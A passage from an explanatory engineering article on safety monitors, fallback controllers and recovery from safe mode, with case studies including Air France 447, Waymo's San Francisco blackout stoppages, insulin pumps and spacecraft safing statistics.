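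In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough to keep deviations within 0.98 metres in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same one-step prediction allowed deviations of up to 11 metres. The table shows the largest deviation across three circular paths, with a fallback controller designed for 1 metre per second, one designed for 1.5, and both together.

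| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Predicting further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for wheel slip and delays that the equations omit. Only the longest prediction kept the robot within one metre in every setup. This is a workable reply to the objection, but it replaces part of the proof with a margin found by testing. A different floor or a heavier load might require a larger margin. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that engineers could calculate it instead.

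The warehouse robot has the same problem on a wet floor. If its braking deceleration falls from 2 to 1 m/s², the switching distance should increase from 1.31 to 2.41 metres. A monitor that still uses 1.31 metres could let the robot hit a shelf at about 1.5 metres per second. The designer could assume a wet floor at all times, but the robot would then switch much earlier than necessary on most days.

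### What a cautious region costs

A region that is too small wastes the learned controller's performance. Having several fallback controllers can help, because the monitor then switches only when none of them could recover. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the main controller was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the monitor switched with two fallback controllers available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one or the other. The gain is modest, and each additional controller adds transitions that can go wrong. With a half-second prediction on the real robot, the pair was the only setup that broke the one-metre limit, and it did so when control passed directly to the faster fallback controller.

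The design interfered little with a reasonably good main controller. Jäger and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of a person driving the robot, then had the network drive it around an urban test track three times. Excluding the start and end of the track, the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for just over a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to show how often the combined system would fail.

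A monitor can also be less cautious if it has more information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety layer that detects obstacles with a laser scanner and simple geometry, and brakes if the car's learned software has missed one. This layer has no lane information, so it may also brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. The new version takes the lane boundaries from the learned software. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

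Bansal and colleagues tested the original and new versions of a safety layer in a driving simulator. They replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so the car drove as if its learned software had missed the obstacle, and ran each case ten times. With an obstacle in its own lane, the unprotected car crashed every time, while both versions of the safety layer stopped the car every time. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs with the original safety layer and in seven with the new one.

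The unprotected car also completed all ten runs with the obstacle in the next lane, because nothing was in its way. That test measures unnecessary braking, so its lack of collisions is not evidence of safety. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planning software and let it search for another route before braking. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, succeeding only when the planner changed lanes early enough.

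### Faults that the monitor and controller share

A monitor can't detect an error that it shares with the controller. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple fallback controller, and Nesti and colleagues isolate the two in separate virtual machines on one computer. Isolation protects the fallback controller from crashes and many attacks, but not from bad data that both use.

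Bansal and colleagues show this with a simple probability model. Suppose a processing stage prepares sensor data for the learned obstacle detector. In the original design, the safety layer doesn't use this stage, so it still detects an obstacle that the learned detector misses. Now suppose the safety layer uses the stage too. If the stage is faulty and the learned detector has missed an obstacle, the probability that the mistake affects the car's driving is

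$$f_1 f_3$$

where $f_3$ is the probability that the fault also spreads to the safety layer and $f_1$ is the probability that a missed obstacle affects the driving. With $f_3 = 0.2$ and $f_1 = 0.9$, for example, the risk rises from zero to 18%. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the safety layer from using any output on which the monitored detector depends.

Bansal and colleagues permit it to use lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. But this definition of independence allows both to depend on a common source. In their simulator, a single neural network produced both outputs, so an internal fault might disturb both at once. They assume that lane detection is correct, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. But if both detections fail, the new design is at least as risky as the original under their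 own model.

The safety layer and the learned software also share the laser scanner. The guarantee depends on the scanner working and on obstacles standing still or moving away. A person walking towards the warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover 1.7 metres before the robot stopped, which would raise the switching distance from 1.31 to about 3 metres.

A shared sensor could also make the warehouse robot's error rate misleading. If the learned controller predicts the robot's position from how far its wheels turn, and the monitor measures the position the same way, both will be wrong when the wheels slip. The two would still agree, so the error rate would stay near 5%. Measuring the position from fixed markers on the floor would reveal the slip.

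A monitor can also depend, less obviously, on assumptions about the controller's output. In the corridor experiment, Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones narrow to avoid constant stops. They reasoned that the zones were wide enough because the neural network's speed commands could never exceed 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output, which removed that limit. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, with the safe controller slowing it several times, but the reasoning behind the width of the side zones no longer held.

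### When the fallback keeps the vehicle safe but loses the mission

A recoverable region covers only the requirements its designer included. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe for the moment but make a car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. Tsai and Hariri tested six designs in a simulator, with 108 runs each. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor.

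Tsai and Hariri added a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the mission would become impossible, which raised the success rate to 73%. The success rate was 52% when the monitor looked only one step ahead, because it often reacted too late, and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. In runs without faults, the four-step version wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

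In all 30 of the remaining failures analysed, the fallback controller took over but could not save the mission. It could only follow the lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Unsafe driving also occurred in 24 of these failures. The monitor tested whether the mission was still possible, but not whether this fallback controller could complete it. To close that gap, a designer would have to calculate the recoverable region for the mission as well, or give the fallback controller a way to plan a new route.

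## When is stopping or handing over to a person unsafe?

Stopping is usually a good fallback for the warehouse robot, because it rarely hurts anyone by standing in an aisle. But if it stops in front of a fire exit, it could trap people in a burning building. An aircraft in cruise can't stop at all, and a car can stop almost anywhere but may then block an ambulance. Whether a state is safe depends on the place and on what is happening nearby, so a vehicle well inside its recoverable region can still do harm by standing still.

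*Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body camera video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo robotaxi out of the way. The car was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, so a monitor that measured only crash risk would have rated this one as safe.

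The other common fallback is to hand control to a person. That works only if someone is free to take over and has time to understand what has gone wrong.

### Airbus flight-control laws

An airliner has to keep flying after a fault, so Airbus designed its computers to drop functions in steps. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Engineers call the rule for converting sidestick signals into surface movements a flight-control law, and the A330 has three main ones.

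| Law | What the sidestick does | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a change in the flight path or a rate of roll, and the computers work out the surface movements | The computers prevent stalls, excessive speed, extreme pitch and bank, and overloading of the airframe |
| Alternate | Works as in normal law for pitch, but in one version moves the roll surfaces directly | Protection against overloading remains, but the aircraft can stall |
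| Direct | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick, and the pilots trim the aircraft by hand | None, only warnings |

If the computers stop working altogether, the pilots can keep the aircraft under control with the rudder pedals and a trim wheel while they try to restart the computers.

The flight control law in use depends on which computers and sensors still work. A protection can act wrongly if its measurements are wrong, as the false angle of attack on Qantas flight 72 showed. Withdrawing a protection when its data become doubtful avoids that danger, but the pilots must then prevent a stall themselves, possibly with the same doubtful data on their displays. Unlike the warehouse robot's drift mode, which tightens the limits on its controller, alternate law removes limits on the pilot, who therefore needs more skill than in normal law.

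### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers could no longer determine the aircraft's speed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls changed from normal to alternate law. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, so the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four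 and a half minutes after the handover.

The probes recovered within about a minute, and the aircraft could have stayed in level flight if the crew had held a suitable pitch and thrust. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. It also concluded that surprise contributed heavily to the first wrong inputs, and that no display clearly showed the crew that the airspeed measurements disagreed.

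The stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned, so the correct action appeared to cause the warning. A monitor that lacks valid data should signal that fact, because operators can easily take silence to mean that all is well.

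The guard condition for disconnecting the autopilot was reasonable, since an autopilot can't fly safely without reliable airspeed readings, but the crew was not prepared for the mode that followed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on the same aircraft type and kept control, so the handover did not make a crash inevitable. But a system that relies on a person as its fallback also has to show that person which measurement failed and what still works. It might also hold the last safe pitch and thrust for a few seconds while the crew takes over.

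### The minimal risk condition and UN Regulation 157

Engineers of automated cars call their safe state a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car may reach it by pulling into a parking space or by stopping in its lane, although stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a busy road.

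UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane while the driver stays ready to take over. It first applied up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. A handover works as follows:

1. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the system makes its warning more insistent within four seconds.
3. If there is still no response, the system may start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the first request. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately.
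4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally within its lane, while aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Unless the failure is severe, the system therefore has to keep driving safely for over half a kilometre after it requests a handover. Time alone is not enough to make a handover safe. The Air France crew had less than ten seconds' notice, but they had over four minutes after that and still didn't understand what was happening.

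Robotaxis have no driver to hand over to, so they must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that SAE's definition of this condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. SAE's level 4 systems can reach a safe stop without human help, while level 3 systems rely on a person to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a robotaxi arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not.

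On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating governments on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't enter into force before late January 2027.

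### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

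In some cases, however, a car asked the company's remote staff to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, explains that the cars wait until staff respond, which usually happens promptly. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited.

The following timeline combines Waymo's filing with three other accounts. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) draws on the city's emergency records. Smart Cities Dive (2025) gives the power company's times. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

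| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The power company begins to experience a significant outage |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
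| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stalled cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

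Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power. It initially kept the number of stoppages confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026) but released it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and required outside assistance. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals. Some later accounts confuse the stops with the cars. For example, the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

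City records show some of the disruption to other people. SFMTA found 42 separate reports involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone. They were probably on hold for most of that time, including most of one 53-minute call. SFMTA warns that staff had little time to keep records and that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself. Most of the day's extra emergency calls did not involve autonomous vehicles.

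Regulation 157 requires a system to take another action if the driver doesn't answer within a set time. By Waymo's description, its cars had no such limit and kept waiting for an answer. Pulling over or crossing cautiously after a set time would have made the confirmation procedure less dependent on staff, though either response could also go wrong in a crowded intersection.

### How a queue for human help grows

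A person who can supervise many machines on an ordinary day may be unable to do so when all of them need help at once. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a minute, and its staff can answer 60. The queue grows by 40 requests a minute, so after half an hour 1,200 are waiting. If staff answer them in order, the last one waits $1{,}200/60$, or 20 minutes. More generally, a car that asks for help $t$ minutes into the surge waits

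$$\frac{(100-60)\,t}{60} = \frac{2t}{3}\ \text{minutes}$$

Three minutes into the surge, a new request already waits two minutes, so the company has very little time to notice the problem and respond.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 50 a minute after half an hour, staff can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so clearing it takes two hours. A similar backlog may explain why San Francisco received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, although the cars also had to return to their depots through dark intersections.

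Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow rapidly. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If every 100 waiting cars cause five extra requests a minute by blocking others, the hypothetical queue reaches about 2,800 after half an hour instead of 1,200.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. But SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details that Waymo declined to disclose at the same hearing. An average ratio also does little to show whether operators could keep up during a blackout, when many cars in one area need the same help within minutes.

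A warehouse with 50 robots could have the same problem. If a leaking roof wets the floor and every robot latches in safe mode, one inspector who needs ten minutes per robot will take over eight hours to check them all.

### Waymo's critics and the official response

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that experts suspected the blackout had cut the cellular link between cars and staff. Waymo later blamed the number of requests instead. The two failures need different remedies, since extra staff can't help a car that has no connection.

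Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. A car was already blocking firefighters at 2:20 p.m., which partly supports his view. But Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, and a single blocked road would be a weak reason to stop a whole fleet. The jump in requests at 5 p.m. was a much clearer trigger, and Waymo took almost an hour to act on it.

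Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that blackouts are not rare in California. She wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert in effect monitors the whole fleet, so it can detect a pattern that no single car could. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. In the invented example, halving the requests from 100 to 50 a minute would bring them below the staff's capacity and prevent the backlog. However, the cars would then make more of the difficult decisions alone. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so it would need to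 show that crossing without them does not cause more collisions.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. According to KQED, it would not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices. A state law required operators to have a hotline by July 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

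No regulator appears to have published findings on the cause of the stoppages. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on the blackout or emergency planning, although San Francisco had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority.

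### Other fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, followed by minor collisions but no injuries. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger says he spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. His calls from the car's screen kept disconnecting.

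Unlike the San Francisco stoppage, the one in Wuhan seems to have started within the company's own systems. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to dependence on central cloud systems. If every car stops when it loses a shared service, one fault can put a whole fleet into its fallback at once. Safety analysis of a single car won't reveal this risk, because traffic can usually get around one car stopped on an expressway, but 100 stopped cars can close the road.

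Two smaller cases come from a registry of incidents, which is weaker evidence than official records. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power and needed towing, so waiting is safe only while the battery lasts. The second case suggests some progress. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and then paused service at about 11 a.m. Floods still stranded at least two cars, one of which blocked traffic.

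Restricting a fleet can be an alternative to stopping it. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones. The order resembles drift mode because it removes the riskiest part of the job.

### Needless handovers and insulin pumps

Frequent handovers may lead people to stop using the automatic mode, even if each handover is safe. There is clinical evidence of this from insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose and the pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, while the user still enters meals. The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, left its automatic mode when, for example, sensor data were missing or glucose stayed too high for too long. The user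 then had to manage the pump, and often had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test before automatic mode could resume.

*Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer et al., 2020) followed 92 young people who started using this system. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using the automatic mode. They rated the calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to keep the system working as its worst aspects. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal et al., 2019), a third of 79 patients had stopped within a year, 62% of them mainly because of sensor problems.

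These studies don't isolate the effect of mode exits, because alarms and calibrations would be annoying even if the pump never left automatic mode, and neither study randomly assigned patients to a version with fewer exits. Still, the patients' reasons fit the idea that a cautious guard condition can make a system less safe overall if it leads people to return to a worse method of control.

The warehouse robot could lose its monitor in the same way. If false alarms kept interrupting a busy supervisor, the supervisor might raise the alarm limit. Requiring two high windows in a row therefore also helps the supervisor keep trusting the monitor.

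### Amazon's case against fallback

Another weakness of a fallback that rarely runs is that nobody knows whether it still works. The Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson makes this argument in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He defines fallback as getting the same result by a different mechanism when the usual one fails, and says Amazon almost never uses it.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website displayed shipping speeds from a database that couldn't keep up with requests, so engineers added a cache, a store of recent answers, to each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the load locked it up. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same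 database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

Gabrielson uses such cases to argue against fallbacks. Engineers find it hard to reproduce the conditions that trigger a fallback, so bugs can remain hidden for years. A fallback can also add load to a system that is already failing. And if a fallback were as good as the main method, the system would use it all the time. *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an earlier essay from Amazon's internal blog, treats the number of modes as one of the most important measures of a distributed system's complexity.

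Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable or to let the calling program handle the error. It also sends data to servers in advance so they can keep working if the source fails. These remedies suit websites better than vehicles. A web server can return an error message and leave the customer to try again, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs some controller to bring it to a stop. The 2001 fallback also relied on a database that couldn't carry the load. A fallback controller that runs on the robot itself avoids that problem, but a pool of remote staff can be overloaded in the same way.

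The objection about hidden bugs does apply to robots, but regular use of the fallback can expose those bugs. Where fallback is essential, AWS recommends running it in production as often as possible. Suppose software updates break the warehouse robot's fallback controller once every two years on average, and only a test reveals the fault. The fallback would be out of order about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.5% of the time with weekly tests, provided that each test detects every fault and engineers repair it immediately.

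Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, which is called fault injection. Netflix, for example, built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down Netflix's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to fix whatever breaks. A robot test could cut power to the learned controller in an empty aisle and measure how far the robot travels before it stops.

Testing one machine at a time would not have prevented Amazon's outage or the jams in San Francisco. Gabrielson notes that simulating a single cache failure would have missed the problem, which arose only when failures occurred on many machines at once. Waymo found that its confirmation requests worked well in smaller outages. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills with city officials, and SFMTA wants regulators to require tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road, with requirements that increase with fleet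 size. A comparable drill for the warehouse would put all 50 robots into safe mode together and measure how long the last one waits for an inspector.

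## How does a system get out of safe mode?

A system needs more evidence to leave safe mode than to enter it, since its metrics may look normal only because the faulty part is off. When the warehouse robot's fallback controller takes over, the learned controller stops steering and so makes no errors. If the monitor counted this period as normal, it would hand control back within minutes, with the worn wheel still in place. The monitor should instead treat a metric as missing whenever the function it measures is off.

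A system usually has time to collect better evidence before it leaves safe mode. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Simplex* (2023) that a switch to the safe controller has to be quick, while a slow decision to switch back does not endanger the system. This holds only while the safe state lasts, so a spacecraft with a draining battery can't delay the decision.

### The recovery sequence

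The first three steps take place in safe mode and the rest in recovery mode:

1. Save the recent sensor readings, commands and mode changes, because a restart or repair may erase them.
2. Find the cause.
3. Repair the fault, or roll back to an earlier version that worked.
4. Run the main controller in shadow, which means scoring its decisions without carrying them out.
5. Restore functions in stages, starting with the least risky.
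6. Confirm that the metrics stay normal at full function.
7. Return to safe mode at the first breach during any of these tests.

NASA's Jupiter probe Juno began recovering from safe mode in April 2025. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), the team restored the fast data link, started diagnostics on the flight software and planned to retrieve the data from before and after the event. Early signs suggested that Jupiter's radiation belts had triggered safe mode. If so, there may be nothing to repair, but the problem can recur when the spacecraft next passes through the belts.

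A rollback helps if a software change caused the fault. For spacecraft under cyberattack, Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* recommends a safe mode that runs only validated software and settings and can restore programs to their pre-attack state. A rollback won't fix a worn wheel, and the old version may contain the same flaw as the new one.

Once someone has replaced the wheel, the warehouse robot could go through these stages:

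| Stage | Who steers | Conditions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fallback controller, with the learned one in shadow | Normal aisles, 0.5 m/s | 10 windows |
| 2 | Learned controller | Empty aisle, no load, 0.5 m/s | 5 windows |
| 3 | Learned controller | Normal aisles and loads, 1 m/s | 5 windows |
| 4 | Learned controller | Normal aisles and loads, 2 m/s | 20 windows |

The last stage matters because some faults disappear at low speed. If passing requires 140 errors or fewer, the same limit as in learning mode, a healthy robot almost always passes and one with a 10% error rate almost never does. About one in 20 robots with an 8% error rate would pass by chance.

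A broken hard limit should count as a breach and end the test at once, but a single window with 11 errors should not. If it did, a healthy robot would fail the last stage about one time in five, and the third return to safe mode within 24 hours would trigger the latch. The total number of errors over 20 windows is a fairer measure.

These tests can show that a known fault has gone, but they are too short to rule out rare dangerous mistakes. Even if none of the 2,000 decisions in the last stage is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous decisions could be as high as about one in 670 (at 95% confidence), or one every seven minutes.

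### What shadow running cannot show

Shadow running is safe because the controller's decisions have no effect, but this also limits what we can learn from it. The warehouse robot's usual metric doesn't work in stage 1 because the learned controller predicts where its own command would take the robot, while the robot follows the fallback's command. The monitor has to either compare the two commands or have the learned controller predict the result of the command the robot carried out.

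Small mistakes also don't add up in shadow. Suppose each of the learned controller's decisions would move the robot 1 cm too far to the left. In shadow, the fallback keeps the robot on its line, so every decision looks nearly perfect. If the learned controller were in charge, the robot would be half a metre off after 50 decisions, or 30 seconds, and would hit the shelf.

Running the learned controller in shadow mode for longer would not expose this problem, because it would still never encounter the situations that its own mistakes create. It would also be tested only at the speeds and on the routes that the fallback chooses. And comparing its commands with the fallback's can make a good controller look bad, for example if it would pass a pillar on the left and the fallback passes it on the right.

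Shadow running is still a useful first test, since it can reveal crashes, late outputs and wildly wrong commands at no risk. But testing how the controller handles the results of its own decisions requires a period of real control, with tight limits and the fallback ready.

### The recovery of Proba-3

The European mission Proba-3 went through most of this sequence in 2026. Its two spacecraft fly in formation to create artificial eclipses. The Occulter blocks the Sun so that the Coronagraph can photograph the Sun's outer atmosphere.

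ESA's *Where is Proba-3’s Coronagraph* (2026) reports that an anomaly on the weekend of 14–15 February made the Coronagraph gradually lose its orientation and kept it from entering safe mode. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun, and the battery drained quickly. The spacecraft then went into survival mode, where it keeps only minimal electronics on and sends no data to Earth.

Operators had no contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph spacecraft for more than a month. On 19 March, ESA's *Proba-3's Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) announced that a ground station in Spain had received a signal and that the spacecraft was stable in safe mode. The operators then began checking it for damage from a month without power.

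According to ESA's *We're back*, the operators checked the subsystems one by one and corrected the software fault behind the anomaly. They then successfully repeated the operation that had set off the chain of events in February. The mission flew in formation for the first time since the anomaly, and the scientists confirmed that the main instrument was working before routine operations resumed.

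Repeating the critical operation was probably the most informative check, because it tested the correction itself. Healthy subsystems would have shown only that the spacecraft had survived. The repeat also carried some risk, so it made sense to check everything else first.

### How long spacecraft take to recover

The best statistics on safe mode come from a record of 240 entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, a common tool in reliability research, to the times between entries and another to the recovery times. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, gives the probability that an event has not yet happened by time $t$ as

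$$R(t) = e^{-(t/\theta)^{\beta}}$$

The scale $\theta$ is the time by which 63% of events have happened. The shape $\beta$ determines how the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet changes with waiting time. The chance falls if $\beta$ is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1.

| Quantity | Shape | Scale | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between entries to safe mode | 0.87 | 228 days | 245 days |
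| Recovery time | 1.14 | 59 hours | 56 hours |

With a shape parameter of 0.87, the rate of new safe-mode entries is about 36% higher ten days after the previous entry than 100 days after it. Incomplete repairs could explain this, but so could combining reliable and unreliable spacecraft in one dataset, because the unreliable ones account for most of the short gaps between entries.

A mixture of two Weibull distributions fitted recovery times better than a simpler model, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. About 95% of recoveries follow a distribution with a scale of 52 hours, and the other 5% cluster around nine days. A mission that plans only for the average recovery time would be unprepared for the nine-day recoveries.

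The total time lost is longer than the recovery time, because someone first has to notice the problem. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed Mars orbiter in contact with Earth for four hours every three days. The table breaks down the orbiter's average time lost per event, assuming the fitted recovery time begins when the problem is discovered.

| Part of the lost time | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
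| Discovery | About 32 hours | Average wait for the next contact |
| Analysis and correction | 56 hours | Mean of the fitted distribution |
| Return to normal operations | 12 hours | Assumed in the simulation |
| Signal travel | 3 to 22 minutes each way | Distance between Earth and Mars |

The total is about 100 hours, of which signal travel is a tiny part. Daily contact would cut the average discovery time to about eight hours, saving a full day per event. With a mean of 245 days between safe mode entries, the orbiter would lose 1% to 2% of its time.

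These figures are limited because Pujari and colleagues treat all events as independent and from the same population, leave out Galileo's recovery times, and exclude cascading events, in which one entry to safe mode leads to another. Juno, for example, entered safe mode twice within about two hours in April 2025, though the fitted distribution gives such a short gap a probability of only about 0.1%. Yet it had only four unexpected entries in almost nine years at Jupiter, while the fitted mean suggests about 13.

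Predictions for a single mission vary with the model. For six years of the Mars orbiter's operation, the Weibull models predicted 19 safe-mode entries at the 99.7th percentile. A machine-learning model that took mission type into account predicted 11.

A spacecraft can also recover even when its original plan has been disrupted. The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo fired its thrusters on 21 November 2026 to enter orbit around Mercury. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* reports that controllers found the probe in safe mode when they regained its signal after a planned loss of contact, and traced the problem to a software glitch that had ended the burn early. Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, reports that the burn achieved about 77% of the planned change in velocity. The probe still reached a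 stable orbit, but each later manoeuvre builds on the ones before it.

Electric propulsion makes this problem worse because the engines have to run for weeks or months, and they produce no thrust while the spacecraft is in safe mode. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) presents a neural network that plans a new course from the moment thrust returns and predicts whether the spacecraft can still arrive on time.

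### Circuit breakers

Distributed software often automates the whole cycle of failure and recovery with a circuit breaker, a small program that sits between a service and the programs that call it. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, where a closed switch lets current flow:

- In the closed state, requests go through and the breaker counts failures. Too many failures open it.
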